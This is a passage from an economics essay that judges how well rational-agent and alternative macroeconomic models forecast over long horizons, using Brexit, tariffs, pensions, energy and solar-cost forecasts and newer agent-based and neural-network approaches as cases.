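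Their test starts from the fact that the observed change in, say, a price is the effect of the policy plus the effect of all other shocks. If the model is right about the policy, then subtracting its prediction leaves only the other shocks, which should have nothing to do with the tariffs. The test statistic is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n\,\big(\Delta y_n^{\text{observed}} - \Delta y_n^{\text{predicted}}\big)$$

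where $z_n$ measures how far tariffs affect outcome $n$, expressed as a deviation from the average. It should be close to zero for a good model, however large the other shocks are.

Suppose a government puts a 20 per cent tariff on two of four products, and the model predicts that their prices will rise by 10 per cent. Here are two possible outcomes.

| Product | Tariff | Predicted price change | Actual change, case A | Actual change, case B |
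|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

In case A the tariff raised prices by 10 per cent on average, as predicted, and the remaining variation is noise. The errors are as large for products without a tariff as for products with one, and the statistic is zero. In case B the tariff raised prices by 20 per cent, twice the prediction, and the statistic is well above zero. But the correlation between predicted and actual changes, the measure used in Kehoe's comparison, is 0.64 in case A and 0.86 in case B. It therefore makes the model look better in the case where its prediction is wrong. Adão and colleagues found the same in some of their simulations.

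They then tested a well-known model of the American tariffs of 2018–19 on China and other countries, and of those countries' retaliatory tariffs. The model predicted the effect on American welfare through import prices, export prices and tariff revenue. The test did not reject that prediction, and the estimated error was small. It did reject versions of the model with different values for some important parameters, which shows that it could detect errors. It also rejected the original model's predictions for some individual outcomes. The model was therefore useful for its original purpose, estimating the welfare effect, but not for predicting every outcome.

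This is the most encouraging evidence for rational-agent models of trade, but it is quite narrow. The test assumes that governments did not choose their tariffs in response to other things already moving prices. The episode lasted a couple of years, and the model had no forward-looking households whose expectations might have been wrong. Adão and colleagues see their work as part of a programme that Lucas set out in 1980. Lucas wrote that the more often a model gives the right answers to simple questions, "the more we trust its answers to harder questions". It is unclear whether a fifty-year projection is just a harder question of the same kind.

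### Britain leaves the European Union

Britain's departure from the European Union is a rare chance to check many economists' predictions about a single large policy change. Britain voted to leave in June 2016, to most people's surprise. It left in January 2020, and new trade rules took effect in January 2021, with no tariffs but many new checks and regulations. The numerous forecasts economists made before the vote can now be compared with nearly ten years of data.

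The Treasury's prediction was the first of these to fail. In May 2016 it predicted that a vote to leave the European Union would cause GDP to fall for four quarters and leave it 3.6 per cent lower after two years than if Britain had voted to stay. Britain did not go into recession. The Bank of England also expected too much damage too soon. According to a University of Cambridge presentation, it cut its 2017 growth forecast from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent after the vote, but growth was 1.7 per cent.

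The Treasury's short-term forecast did not come from a rational-agent model. *Brexit* (Latorre, Olekseyuk and colleagues, 2019), which sorts twelve models by method, lists it as a vector autoregression linked to NiGEM, a large model made up mostly of estimated relations between broad totals such as spending and exports. The Treasury estimated how spending had responded to uncertainty in the past and assumed that the vote would cause half as much uncertainty as the financial crisis had in 2009. It also assumed that the government would start the formal process of leaving at once, but that happened nine months later. Uncertainty about a trade deal years away need not affect people as a banking collapse does, so this looks like a case of the problem Lucas described. The forecast was still right that the vote would reduce output. Later research by Benjamin Born and co-authors put the loss by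 2018 at between 1.7 and 2.5 per cent of GDP, enough to slow a growing economy but not to shrink it.

Nine of the twelve models that Latorre and colleagues examined were trade models in which households and firms optimise, mostly without expectations about the future. In most of the models, a "hard" Brexit, with ordinary tariffs between Britain and the EU, lowers GDP by 1.2 to 4.5 per cent, and a "soft" one by roughly half that. The largest of these losses depended heavily on the assumption that Britain would have 1.2 million fewer people.

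Another rational-agent forecast, by Patrick Minford, was very different. The mainstream forecasts relied on past patterns of trade between countries. Minford, following Lucas, argued that a change as big as leaving the EU would make those patterns a poor guide. His own model implied a gain of about 4 per cent if Britain abolished all its import tariffs. It assumed that the prices of manufactured and farm goods would fall by 10 per cent, and that buyers would switch suppliers completely for the smallest difference in price, which is far from how they behave. Britain did not abolish its tariffs, so nobody can check the 4 per cent directly. But the case shows that an economist can accept the Lucas critique and still build a worse model than the ones they criticise.

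*The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by the end of 2025, UK GDP per head was 6 to 8 per cent lower than it would have been without Brexit. The latest version estimates that investment was 12 to 13 per cent lower, while an earlier version gave an upper figure of 18 per cent.

| Source of the figure | Optimising agents? | Effect on British GDP, per cent |
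|---|---|---|
| Most trade models, hard Brexit | Yes | −1.2 to −4.5 |
| Treasury and other macroeconometric models | Few or none | −3 to −8 |
| Average of forecasts collected by the IMF in 2016 | Mixed | −4 |
| Dhingra and co-authors, long-run effect of lower trade | No | −6.3 to −9.4 (per head) |
| Estimated loss by 2021 | | −4 to −6 |
| Estimated loss by 2025 | | −6 to −8 |

The average forecast was about right after five years and too optimistic after nine. Swati Dhingra and co-authors made the closest forecast for 2025, using the past statistical relation between trade and income instead of their own trade model. Its accuracy may be partly luck, since other researchers using a similar method estimated losses anywhere from 6 to 26 per cent and warned readers not to take the figures too seriously.

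The average five-year forecast also seems to have been right for the wrong reason. Most of the models predicted losses from trade barriers, but there were no new barriers until January 2021, after much of the damage had happened. Bloom and colleagues surveyed firms and found that around 40 per cent named Brexit as one of their three main sources of uncertainty just after the vote, and about 55 per cent did so in early 2019. Nearly a tenth of finance chiefs spent six hours or more a week preparing for Brexit.

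Rational firms would also have delayed investment. Suppose a factory costs 100 and will earn 130 if trade with the EU stays easy and 80 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now yields an average gain of 5. Waiting until the deal is known, and building only if it is good, yields an average gain of 15, minus whatever the firm loses by starting late. Each time politicians postponed the decision, firms had a reason to wait again. A rational-agent model can include this, but the static trade models couldn't because they didn't represent time. Modellers would also have had to predict five years of negotiations, which is more a political problem than an economic one.

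Daily Ittefaq (2026) reported from the study that about half the total loss came from surprise and uncertainty, and the other half from the trade barriers. If so, the barriers caused a loss of 3 to 4 per cent, which is within the range that the trade models gave. The models would then have been roughly right about the effect of the barriers, and the error was to treat that effect as the total loss.

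All of these comparisons depend on an estimate of how Britain would have done had it stayed, which nobody can observe. Bloom and colleagues estimated it in two ways. Comparing Britain with 33 other rich countries gives a loss of 8 per cent, the average of five weighting methods whose results range from 6 to 10 per cent. One of the five gives the United States a weight of 61 per cent, and critics say the study doesn't fully account for America's technology boom or the rise in European energy prices in 2022. Bloom replies that Britain was growing fast before the vote and could have at least partly kept up with the United States. Comparing British firms that had close ties to the EU with firms that had few gives a loss of 6 per cent. This method doesn't depend on a comparison with the United States, but it assumes that firms without close ties lost nothing. If they lost customers too, the true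 loss is higher.

Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumed that Brexit would reduce productivity by 4 per cent in the long run. Bloomberg's *Brexit Hit to UK Economy Double Official Estimate, Study Finds* (2025) contrasts this with Bloom and colleagues' estimate of a 6 to 8 per cent loss. Centre for European Reform's *Predictions of £40bn hit to public finances from Brexit ‘correct’* makes clear that the official figure refers to productivity, however, and Bloom and colleagues put that loss at 3 to 4 per cent. Most of the rest of their figure comes from lower employment and investment. As a forecast of productivity, the official figure has held up well so far.

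Bloom and colleagues find that the economic loss from Brexit was still growing in the latest data, and a trade model does not predict when it should stop growing. *Brexit's slow‑burn hit to the UK economy*, by Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, points out that forecasters in 2016 assumed most of the damage would come within five years. The trade barriers had been in place for only five years by the end of 2025.

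## Forecast records ten to fifty years ahead

Economists have had nearly ten years to check their Brexit forecasts, which is a long test for the field. They rarely check forecasts for twenty-five or fifty years ahead, and most of the long-range records that exist come from methods without optimising agents. A rational-agent model that cannot match the accuracy of these methods adds nothing to a long-range forecast, though it may be useful for other purposes.

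### Ten variables over 150 years

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024; journal version 2026) tested six statistical models on annual data going back to about 1870. The data covered ten variables for 7 to 18 countries each, or 136 series. For each series, they used the first 48 years, such as 1871 to 1918 for income per head, to forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward a year and repeated this until the data ran out. Each forecast was a range that should contain the outcome 68 per cent of the time. They chose 68 per cent because outcomes outside a 95 per cent range are too rare to count, even in 150 years of data.

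The models contain no households or firms, and each uses only the past values of the series it forecasts. They differ mainly in how long they assume a disturbance lasts. A fixed-average model treats each year as the average plus a fresh random draw, while a random walk treats every change as permanent. Their ranges around the central forecast are

$$\pm\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{h}+\frac{1}{T}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \pm\,\sigma_u\sqrt{\frac{(h+1)(2h+1)}{6h}}$$

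where $h$ is the horizon, $T$ the number of years of data, $\sigma$ the typical distance of a year from the average, and $\sigma_u$ the typical change from one year to the next. With 48 years of data and a $\sigma$ of 2 points, the first range narrows from ±0.7 points at 10 years to ±0.4 at 50, because good and bad years cancel. If an interest rate typically moves by 1 point a year, the second range widens from ±2 points to ±4.1. A forecaster who misjudges how long disturbances last will therefore be either badly overconfident or too vague to be useful.

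The autoregression lies in between, because it carries a fraction of last year's deviation into this year. The table gives the median hit rate for four of the models, with the middle half of the hit rates in brackets. The stable variables are the growth of income per head, productivity, population, money and prices, and the return on shares. The drifting ones are short and long interest rates, real exchange rates and the share of investment in GDP.

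| Variables and model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, fixed average | 50% (39–66) | 42% (27–63) | 27% (13–59) |
| Stable, autoregression | 70% (61–80) | 66% (53–78) | 54% (28–80) |
| Stable, flexible persistence | 73% (66–80) | 67% (55–77) | 58% (32–81) |
| Stable, random walk | 95% (90–97) | 98% (95–99) | 100% (98–100) |
| Drifting, autoregression | 55% (45–65) | 40% (27–58) | 31% (24–50) |
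| Drifting, random walk | 70% (58–77) | 72% (39–84) | 78% (44–89) |

Lunsford and West conclude that reasonably well-calibrated forecasts are possible up to 25 years ahead if the forecaster picks a model that suits the variable. They found no well-calibrated model for forecasts 50 years ahead. The random walk's perfect score for stable variables is also a failure, because its ranges were about 24 times as wide as the fixed-average model's.

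The fifty-year result partly reflects a lack of evidence. Each country's record contains only two fifty-year periods that don't overlap. A perfect method would be right about both 46 per cent of the time, about one 44 per cent of the time and about neither 10 per cent of the time, so its hit rates would also vary widely from series to series. Adding countries provides limited extra evidence because the Depression and the world wars hit many of them at once.

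The success at 25 years is encouraging for long-range forecasting. The forecasts spanned the Depression, the Second World War and the post-war boom, yet growth fell within the ranges given by models with fixed parameters about as often as it should have. Average growth was evidently steady enough for ordinary variation to cover most of its shifts. But nothing in the models explains why that steadiness should continue beyond those 150 years. The records also begin about a century after the Industrial Revolution started in Britain, so they leave out the best-known change in average growth.

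Wider ranges are more likely to contain the outcome, so Lunsford and West also used a score that adds the width of a range to 6.25 times the distance by which the outcome missed it. A lower score is better. If growth turns out to be 2.2 per cent, a range of 1 to 2 scores 2.25 and a range of 0.5 to 2.5 scores 2. For the stable variables, the fixed-average model and the autoregression scored about the same at every horizon, because the extra width raised the score about as much as the extra hits lowered it. To beat them, a rational-agent model would have to produce narrower ranges that contained the outcome as often.

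### Ranges for a forecaster who does not know how long shocks last

The row for flexible persistence comes from a method in Müller and Watson (2016), *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*. The method keeps only the average of a series and twelve smooth waves fitted to it, because we can learn little about average growth over the next fifty years from a recession that ends within two. For American data from 1947 to 2014, the fastest of these waves takes about eleven years to complete a cycle.

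They then consider different degrees of persistence, from series that later make up for a bad spell, through series in which shocks fade quickly, to random walks. Each degree implies a different range for the future. The method weights the degrees by how well they fit the waves and combines the results. Growth in American income per head does not look like a random walk, but it is unclear from the data whether the economy partly catches up after a slump or keeps growing slowly for a while.

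A forecast range that averages over possible patterns can contain the outcome less often than intended if the true pattern is an unfavourable one. Müller and Watson calculated that a 67 per cent range built this way could contain the outcome only 54 per cent of the time in the worst case. They therefore widened the range until it contained the outcome at least 67 per cent of the time for every pattern in a broader family. The hardest pattern to guard against is an average that drifts slowly beneath large short-run swings, much like the interest rate that Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson's Bayesian forecasters mispredicted for decades.

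For the fifty years after 2014, the forecast range for American growth was 1.5 to 2.4 per cent a year before it was widened and 0.7 to 2.4 per cent after. Under the wider range, Americans in 2064 would be between 1.4 and 3.3 times as rich as in 2014, with about one chance in three that the outcome falls outside even this range.

Müller and Watson tested the method on simulated economies whose average growth jumped at random, either about once a decade or about once in 65 years. The jumps resembled past swings in American productivity growth. The widened 67 per cent ranges contained the outcome 67 to 72 per cent of the time. Müller and Watson acknowledge that a large enough break after the forecast can make any method fail.

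Their example of an awkward case is a forecast from 1946. Data for 1901 to 1946 give a 67 per cent range of 0.1 to 3.7 per cent a year for growth over the next 46 years, so Americans in 1992 could have been barely richer than in 1946 or more than five times as rich. Growth turned out to be 2.1 per cent, near the middle of the range. But the economy became far less volatile after the war, and someone who knew this in advance would have given a range of 1.3 to 2.4 per cent. The fall in volatility made the original range too wide, and a rise would have made it too narrow.

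### Projections for American pensions

The US Congressional Budget Office projects growth 75 years ahead to judge whether the pension system can cover its costs. Its 80 per cent range from 2004 was roughly the same as Müller and Watson's unwidened 80 per cent range for 75 years, 1.3 to 2.5 per cent a year. They think the ranges matched because two errors in the office's method cancelled out. The office treated its estimate of average growth as exact, which made its range too narrow, and ignored signs that growth partly makes up for past shortfalls, which made it too wide. It calculated the uncertainty from statistical equations for inputs such as productivity, not from households' plans.

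The Social Security Administration, which runs US public pensions, also projects up to 75 years ahead, but without a formal econometric model. It gives a central projection with a low-cost and a high-cost scenario. Lunsford and West (2021) compared these projections with statistical forecasts. The figures below, for yearly averages over 2021–45, come from a later version of that paper, NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022).

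| Variable, per cent | Social Security (scenarios) | Best statistical model (68% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per head | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.1) | 1.5 (0.7 to 2.3) |
| Inflation | 2.4 (1.8 to 3.0) | 2.4 (−0.4 to 5.1) |
| Long-term interest rate | 4.1 (3.3 to 5.1) | 1.0 (−1.7 to 3.7) |

The agency's central figures for growth and inflation agree with the statistical ones, but its scenarios cover a much narrower range, so readers who take them as the likely limits will be too confident. The random walk can be a poor benchmark for interest rates. It projected the very low rates of 2020 forward, but ten-year American government bonds were yielding more than 4 per cent by late 2022. The agency's judgement on interest rates looks better so far, though most of the period is still to come.

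### American energy use in 2000

Energy forecasts made in the 1960s and 1970s often ended in 2000, so we can now compare them with actual energy use. *What Can History Teach Us* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) makes this comparison for forecasts at least two decades long. Americans used about 103 exajoules of energy in 2000, less than almost every forecaster had thought plausible.

The government's last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo simply extended the past growth rate of 3.6 per cent a year. Its lead forecaster, Dupree, cut the figure in 1975. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future combined trends for separate uses of energy with its staff's judgement. The Hudson-Jorgenson forecast of 1979 came from a more ambitious kind of model. In *U.S. Energy Policy and Economic Growth, 1975-2000*, Hudson and Jorgenson (1974) had joined equations for nine industries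 and for consumers to a model of economic growth. Economists derive such equations by assuming that firms minimise costs and consumers choose what they like best, so this is the closest in the group to a rational-agent model.

| Forecast | Optimising agents? | Exajoules in 2000 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | No | 141 | 37% |
| US government, before the embargo | No | 201 | 95% |
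| Dupree's revision, 1975 | No | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | In part | 168 | 63% |

Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual prices of 2000, but they misjudged how people would respond to them. Craig and colleagues report an argument that models of this type could not represent new technology developed in response to high prices, and that they give the right energy total for 2000 only if one enters prices several times higher than the real ones. For example, if a model cuts energy use by 20 per cent for each doubling of the price, but a doubling really cuts it by 40 per cent once firms have redesigned cars and refrigerators, the price in the model must rise almost fivefold to produce the 40 per cent cut. Assuming that agents optimise did not prevent the error, because the model still needed past data to measure how strongly they respond.

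The most accurate of the four forecasts, the 1963 study, was partly lucky. It was almost exactly right about 1980 because energy use grew faster than forecast before the embargo and more slowly afterwards. An economist who had checked it in 1980 would have trusted it too much. Analysts at the California Energy Commission did better by considering a simple physical limit. They correctly predicted that growth in electricity use would slow, because nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning by the late 1970s.

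### The cost of solar power

Integrated assessment models link the economy, energy and the climate to find the best way of reaching a climate target, and they assume that economic agents make optimal decisions. Many also assume perfect foresight, which is stricter than rational expectations because it leaves no forecast errors. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year, and every projection was below 6 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year. Starting from a cost of 100 in 2010, the average projection gives 77 in 2020 and a fall of 6 per cent a year gives 54, while the actual cost was about 20.

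Foresight contributed to this error in a roundabout way. The models often assume Wright's law, under which the cost $C$ depends on the total amount $x$ that firms have ever produced:

$$C = a\,x^{-b}$$

If each doubling of $x$ cuts the cost by 20 per cent, five doublings cut it by two-thirds. Modelled agents who foresee this build solar panels faster than any real industry could, to reach the low costs sooner. To prevent this, modellers add limits on how fast solar power can grow and a floor below which its cost cannot fall. They have had little evidence for either, and the real cost has repeatedly fallen below the floors.

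Way and colleagues recommend forecasting costs directly from Wright's law, without modelling agents, and basing the margin of error on how erratic past progress was. Earlier researchers tested this method on 50 technologies, making about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

The comparison makes the simple method look somewhat better than it is. In the tests on solar power, the forecaster was told how many panels firms went on to build, while the modelling teams had to estimate it. The teams also call their results projections, not forecasts, and their projections for fossil fuels have been better. Forecasts that leave out agents can also be flawed. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, by Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, criticises forecasts that fit past data too closely or select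 convenient data. But a government that used the solar projections to decide whether clean energy was affordable would have been badly misled.

### Why economists rarely score rational-agent models this way

Many modern rational-agent models are too young for such a test. Smets and Wouters published theirs in 2007, so its first 25-year forecast cannot be checked until the 2030s. By the time a forecast can be checked, modellers have usually moved on to a newer version. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, observe that forecasters rarely review their own past work.

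Even a failed projection may not count against the model. The US Energy Information Administration compares its old projections with outcomes, but its main projection assumes that current laws stay the same, so an error may result from a new law. Sometimes the forecast changes the outcome, for example when people save energy because of a warning about shortages. Craig and colleagues doubt that anyone can validate long-range energy models, because validation requires the structure of the system to stay constant over time.

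DSGE models pose a further problem, because scoring their long-run growth forecasts would mostly test the trend built into them. In the Smets-Wouters model, output fluctuates around a trend whose growth rate the economist estimates from past data, and nothing households or firms do can change that rate. The model's forecast of average growth over fifty years is therefore close to its estimate of past growth, whatever it assumes about people's rationality. A fixed growth rate is a tolerable assumption over ten years, since Lunsford and West found that their fixed-average model did about as well at that horizon as the better ones.

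An economist could test such a model without waiting until the 2030s by estimating it on data up to 1970 and forecasting the average for 1971 to 2020. But this would give only one fifty-year result for each country, and the model's designers already knew what happened in those years when they built it.

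## Comparisons with models that drop rational expectations

A model's weak long-range record is a reason to give it up only if another model does better. Economists have proposed many replacements for rational expectations and have recently begun to test some of them against DSGE models and statistical methods.

### What households would have to know

Moll objects to rational expectations mainly in models with many different households, which economists adopted to avoid the problems of the representative agent. In these models, as in his mortgage example, a household has to forecast everyone's wealth to forecast an interest rate.

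Suppose two countries have an average wealth of 100 per household, and therefore the same interest rate. In the first, every household has 100. In the second, half have 200 and half have nothing. Households with 100 add 5 to their wealth each year, those with 200 add 6, and those with nothing spend all they earn. Next year average wealth is 105 in the first country and 103 in the second, so their interest rates differ. A household that looked only at today's interest rate would forecast the same rate for next year in both countries and be wrong in at least one. To do better, it has to know how wealth is distributed and how much everyone else will save.

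An economist solving such a model must work out what households would do under every possible distribution of wealth. A computer might represent one distribution as the share of households in each of 100,000 combinations of income and wealth. Even with 300 combinations, and shares that could only be high or low, there would be about $2 \times 10^{90}$ distributions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have nicknamed the resulting equation the "Monster equation".

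Economists usually avoid this difficulty with approximations. Some assume a single surprise, after which everybody knows all future prices, or replace curved relationships with straight lines. Neither method suits the study of financial crises, in which one more loss can do far more damage than the last. Others assume that households forecast interest rates from average wealth alone, but Moll knows of no evidence that people do this.

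A defender can reply that home buyers, like billiard players, need not solve the equation if a simple habit leads them to nearly the same forecast. But then an economist could put that habit in the model and get nearly the same results with far less work. Lucas and his contemporaries adopted rational expectations partly because it gave them models they could solve and compare with data. In models with many different households, the assumption makes both harder, so one of the best practical reasons for it no longer applies.

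### The "wilderness" and three tests

The usual objection to dropping rational expectations is that it leaves modellers in a "wilderness" of possible alternatives. Thomas Sargent, who helped to develop rational-expectations macroeconomics, wrote that there are "an infinite number of ways to be wrong" and only one way to be right. A forecasting rule with eight adjustable numbers can nearly always fit eight past prices, whatever they were, so the fit is no evidence that people use the rule.

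Moll proposes three tests to narrow the choice of a replacement for rational expectations. The replacement should make the household's problem easier to solve, agree with the evidence on what people expect, and have beliefs respond to what happens in the model, above all when policy changes. The last test is his answer to the Lucas critique. In a stable economy with a long record of prices, beliefs should end up close to the truth. After an unfamiliar event they may be less accurate, but they must still respond.

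The first test rules out more than one might expect. Behavioural macroeconomic models often start from the rational forecast and distort it. In the economist Xavier Gabaix's "cognitive discounting", for example, people expect only a fraction $m$ of any departure from normal:

$$\text{expected price} = \bar p + m\,\left(\mathbb{E}[p] - \bar p\right)$$

If people move a fraction $m = 0.8$ of the way from a normal interest rate $\bar p$ of 2 per cent to a rational forecast $\mathbb{E}[p]$ of 4 per cent, they expect 3.6 per cent. The standard version of diagnostic expectations also begins with the rational forecast. In a model with many different households, people would have to solve the Monster equation to find that forecast before they could distort it. Moll accepts that modellers could distort a simpler forecast instead, but they would first have to specify which one.

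Fixed beliefs fail the third test. Survey forecasts, as Cai used them, also fail it when the question is about a new policy, because nobody has surveyed people who live under that policy. A rule in which farmers move their forecast a fifth of the way towards the latest price does better. It is easy to compute and follows prices when policy changes them, although it ignores policies that the government has announced but not yet carried out.

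Moll favours learning rules of this general kind, including computer science methods in which programs learn by trial and error. He offers no finished replacement, and writes in a footnote, "I only know the problem, not the solution!" His proposal is less radical than it sounds, because agents would still optimise and prices would still adjust until supply equals demand.

Some evidence supports changing only how a model's agents form expectations. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, cite several studies that put learning into estimated DSGE models. Some found that the version with rational expectations forecast less well. Others found that the way people form expectations explains part of the slow movement of inflation and output, which the rational version had attributed to fixed features of the economy. That matters for policy because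 a central bank may be able to change what people expect faster than it can change how firms set prices.

### Simulating Austria person by person

Agent-based models usually drop optimisation and market clearing as well. The modeller gives a large number of simulated people and firms simple rules, lets them trade, and adds up the results. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) recounts that Bergmann built one in 1974 that fitted American data for 1967 to 1970. But for decades economists used such models mainly to show that simple rules can produce booms, crashes and inequality, not to forecast.

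Poledna and colleagues simulated Austria's economy at full scale, with about 4.7 million economically active people, 4.1 million others, and firms in 62 industries. The simulated households spend about 94 per cent of their income on consumption. People in the model forecast output and inflation with a rule that uses only the latest value, its past average and how quickly departures from that average have tended to fade. If inflation averages 2 per cent and half of any departure lasts into the next period, they expect 3 per cent after seeing 4 per cent.

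The team answered the "wilderness" objection by taking most of the model's numbers straight from the census, tax records and national accounts, which left little to adjust. They then tested it out of sample, running it 500 times from each of 39 starting quarters between 2010 and 2019 and averaging the results to forecast up to 12 quarters ahead. They compared its errors with those of several statistical models and an Austrian version of the Smets-Wouters model, and concluded that it "can compete" with these models. In an earlier version of the paper, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) made the stronger claim that it could significantly outperform them "in the long run".

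A draw is still impressive for a model of this kind, but the test was narrow. The 39 quarters contain only three separate three-year periods, all between the financial crisis and the pandemic. The model predicts exports, imports and government spending from their own past values, and exports amount to about half of Austria's output. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from ordinary statistical rules, and it is hard to say how much the simulated households add.

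The model is also less useful for some policy questions than its detail suggests, because its households spend a fixed share of their income and do not react to news about their future pensions. That may be about right for most Danish savers, but not for people who plan ahead. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to all 38 OECD countries and adds housing markets and more realistic differences in wealth, so economists can now judge it on more than one small economy.

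Results from one country can mislead. The model in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* has only about 2,000 simulated workers, who start firms when they see unmet demand and close them when they run out of money. Its forecasts of Austrian growth a year ahead were off by an average of 1.22 percentage points over nine years. In the five years without a crisis, the average error was 0.42 points, close to the 0.48 that earlier research reported for the best Austrian forecasters, but nobody knows in advance which years will be free of crises. The same model overestimated German growth by 3.7 points a year and French growth by 2.8. If the German error continued for ten years, the forecast of income would be more than 40 per cent too high.

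### Forecasters trained on other data

Some recent forecasting methods do not model people. Software companies have trained large neural networks on huge collections of time series, such as electricity use, web traffic and sales, so that they can continue series they were not trained on. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, used three families of these networks, without further training, to forecast New Zealand's growth one quarter ahead.

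Moirai, a family of models from the software company Salesforce, performed best. Between 2009 and 2019, a medium-sized version had a typical error of 0.27 points, against 0.49 and 0.63 for two models that New Zealand's central bank uses. The difference was not statistically significant. Both central bank models are also statistical, so this comparison provides little evidence about models that assume rational agents.

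The largest version of Moirai missed annual growth by an average of 0.15 points in 2017–19 and 2.54 points in the pandemic years of 2020–22. The random-walk forecast missed by much more in the pandemic years, 6.42 points. But Jetwiriyanon and colleagues acknowledge that the networks' training data may have included the series being forecast. If so, the pandemic figures overstate Moirai's accuracy more than the earlier ones do, since a network trained on data from the collapse would not have needed to predict it. The networks' forecasts also stayed biased for some quarters after the shock. And because each forecast used only the past of the series itself, the networks could not be used to estimate the effect of a change in taxes.

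### Households learned from data

In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) combine a neural network with economic theory. They trained the network on repeated interviews with American households from 2014 to 2018 to predict how a household's spending and working hours change when its circumstances do. They put households simulated by the network into a conventional model with firms, a bank and a government, and adjusted that model to fit the economy of 2015–19. Then they ran it from 2014 without correcting it along the way. They compared it with their own version of Mark Gertler's 1999 model, in which workers and retirees plan ahead.

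| Typical error, 2020–24 | Level, learned households | Level, Gertler's model | Growth, learned households | Growth, Gertler's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.45 | 3.69 | 2.71 | 2.66 |
| Consumption | 7.27 | 30.23 | 3.82 | 3.65 |
| Productive capital | 0.65 | 3.21 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Government debt relative to output | 11.87 | 21.93 | 8.92 | 8.70 |

The growth errors are in percentage points a year, and the level errors are roughly percentages. The model with learned households predicted levels better, but the two models did about equally well on annual growth, except for capital. Neither predicted the fall in output in 2020. More than half of the 30 per cent gap in consumption for Gertler's model must have existed before 2020, because the model's growth errors in 2020–24 are too small to have produced a gap of that size. The gap therefore reflects a poor fit to the starting years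 more than a failure to predict later ones. Gertler also built the model to study government debt and pensions, not to forecast.

Mi and colleagues then used both models to simulate heavy government borrowing in the first few years. Households in both models spent more at first. In Gertler's model, the debt reduced productive capital by 1.5 per cent and output by 0.5 per cent. In the model with learned households, capital did not change and output rose by 0.1 per cent. Mi and colleagues accept that their comparison cannot show which model is right, because nobody has observed what would have happened with the extra borrowing. The Lucas critique applies particularly to the learned households, because they respond as Americans did in 2014–18, when the government borrowed far less.

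The predicted and actual distributions of consumption overlapped by 95 per cent, but the network explained only about a fifth of the variation in how individual households changed their spending. By Friedman's standard these household-level errors are acceptable, since the model's purpose is to predict totals. They become a problem if a new policy affects the households whose responses the network got wrong.

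### Economies that may never settle

Bouchaud criticizes most of these models, rational or not, for focusing on equilibrium, because he thinks large economies do not generally settle into one. Some of his models have more than one equilibrium, as in the example of the restaurant that is either full or empty. In others, firms react too strongly to shortages and surpluses and keep overshooting the equilibrium, as the farmers did when they planted $3p^e - 80$ tonnes and expected the last price to repeat.

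A third possibility is that competition makes an economy fragile. If each shortage at one firm causes 0.5 further shortages on average, one initial shortage leads to two in total ($1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots$). If firms then save money by holding smaller stocks, and the figure rises to 0.9, one shortage leads to ten. At 1, the total has no limit. As long as shortages are rare, every firm has a reason to cut its stocks a little more, and together these cuts move the economy towards the point where a small accident can stop it.

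This would explain why output fluctuates so much when economists can seldom identify shocks large enough to account for it. Bouchaud's best evidence is researchers' estimate that each firm that changes its price prompts about 0.9 further price changes among other firms. But he admits that none of his models has yet made a precise prediction that the data clearly confirm. He also says that the two main explanations should produce different patterns in the data. Fragile economies should have many extreme events and long-lasting after-effects, while economies that merely overshoot need not.

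Bouchaud thinks the burden of proof should fall on those who believe in equilibrium. That is a fair point, since economists usually assume that the economy reaches equilibrium quickly and seldom check. But it does not help anyone choose a forecast, because Bouchaud deliberately builds small models to reproduce general patterns, not to predict particular years.

If he is right, long-range forecasts are in more trouble than critics of rational expectations usually claim. In a model he built with the economist Roger Farmer, people's beliefs affect the events they are trying to predict, and opinion suddenly reverses at a rate of roughly

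$$\lambda\, e^{-A/\lambda}$$

a year, where $\lambda$ is how fast people forget the past and $A$ is a constant. With $A = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a reversal comes about once in 1,500 years. If people forget twice as fast, it comes about once in 60 years. A century of data might contain no reversal in the first case and one or two in the second, so an economist could easily mistake one economy for the other. An agent-based model would have the same difficulty as a DSGE model.

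### Long horizons and structural breaks

No rival has yet shown a better record over decades than rational-agent models. Out-of-sample tests of agent-based models reach three years at most. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents software for running the Austrian model, describes that model's success as short-term. The networks in New Zealand forecast one quarter ahead. Mi and colleagues ran their model for a decade but can compare only five years with Gertler's.

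The evidence on structural breaks is nearly as thin. The main case is the pandemic, which was unusual because output recovered quickly. A lasting fall in average growth would be a different test. Learning models have an advantage in principle after such a fall, because the people in them can be wrong for several years after a break, as forecasters were about interest rates. But even a model that gets people's mistakes right needs a figure for average growth in the 2060s, and replacing rational expectations does not provide one.

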